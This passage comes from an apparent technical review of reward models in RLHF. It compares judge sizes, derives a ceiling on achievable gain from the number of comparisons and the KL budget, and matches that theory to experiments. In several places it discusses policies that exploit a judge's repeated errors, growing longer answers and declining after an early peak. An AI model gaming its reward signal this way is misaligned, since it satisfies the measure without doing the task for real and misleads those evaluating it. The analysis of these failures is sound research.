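The top half beats the bottom half each time, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. Label accuracy could explain this without any effect from gradients, because a judge is more likely to be right when it scores two answers far apart.

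Guo and colleagues also compared judges with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for selecting prompts. The policies' win rates were 36.4%, 35.8% and 35.1% on HH-RLHF, and 35.2%, 36.3% and 35.4% on WebGPT, a set of factual questions. The largest judge had no visible advantage at this task, which only requires identifying prompts where the policy's answers differ in quality.

### A ceiling set by comparisons and KL divergence

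The labels discussed so far are those a judge gives to the policy. Aouad and colleagues consider the comparisons used to train the judge. They prove that the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy.

In their model, the gold scores of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The policy starts without any knowledge of the scores and can learn about them only from the comparisons. The upper limit is

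gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The first half of the proof uses K to limit the gain. A policy that does not depend on the scores gives an average answer, and favouring high-scoring answers means moving away from that policy. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + t·s²/2 for every positive t. Choosing t to minimise this limit gives s · √(2K).

The second limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about other answers, so it can expect only an average score from them. Even if it knew everything about the compared answers, it could do no better than pick the best one. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies at most about s · √(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the limit.

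The table gives the ceiling in units of s, for an invented p of 0.01.

| Comparisons | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Using a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by nearly half at K = 10 but not at all at K = 2. With only 3,000 comparisons, letting the policy move further than about K = 4 brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

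Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the ceiling. They choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. A result of the same form holds when the labels contain random Bradley-Terry noise.

Aouad and colleagues tested 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B judges against a 70B gold reference, using both best-of-n and reweighting. Reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to a constant times the judge's score, which gives the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on a fixed pool of answers. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score for every judge and both methods. This pattern doesn't seem to depend on gold scores being normally distributed, since the scores for individual prompts weren't quite normal.

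The formula doesn't include judge size, so the tests can't check a prediction about judge size. Neither method trains a policy, and a trained policy could learn to write answers that its starting version would almost never produce.

The theoretical model leaves out what a judge learned before seeing any comparisons, which is the main thing a larger judge might contribute. With M = 0, the formula puts the maximum gain at zero. Yet Motwani and colleagues used an untrained copy of the policy as the judge, and readers preferred the resulting stories. A real judge can also generalise from one answer to another that appears in no comparison, which the theory reduces to the single number p. The ceiling therefore applies only to what a judge can learn from comparisons, and a judge with enough prior knowledge may do better.

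### Matching the theory to the experiments

Random errors can explain why a weak judge was good enough in some cases. They explain how PairRM could train useful policies, and why a 16-point RewardBench gap between the 2B and 8B judges might change win rates so little. Random errors can't explain why a policy gets worse during training, as Gao and colleagues argued. They also can't explain the accuracy paradox, because fewer random errors always help.

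When a judge repeats the same errors, answers can get longer, performance can decline after an early peak, and a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. However, repeated errors can explain almost any result after the fact. Predicting a result would require measuring the judge's errors on the policy's own answers before training, which few of the experiments did.

Low reward variance may explain why several accurate judges barely improved the policy in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, where judge and policy came from different lines of models, but nobody measured the variance in those runs. Low variance explains the story experiment poorly, because the Answer-Only and Thinking judges both gave the trainer only a letter. It also affects how fast the policy improves, so it doesn't explain why quality falls after a peak.

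Aouad and colleagues' ceiling is consistent with the slow gains from labelling more comparisons, and it suggests that a short run with little KL divergence may not show the value of a better-trained judge. But the formula gives all five judge sizes in the story experiment the same ceiling, because they were trained on the same roughly 21,800 comparisons. The 163 Elo points between the policies trained with the 4B and 14B Answer-Only judges must come from how close each judge gets to that ceiling or from what it had learned before that training, and the theorem covers neither.
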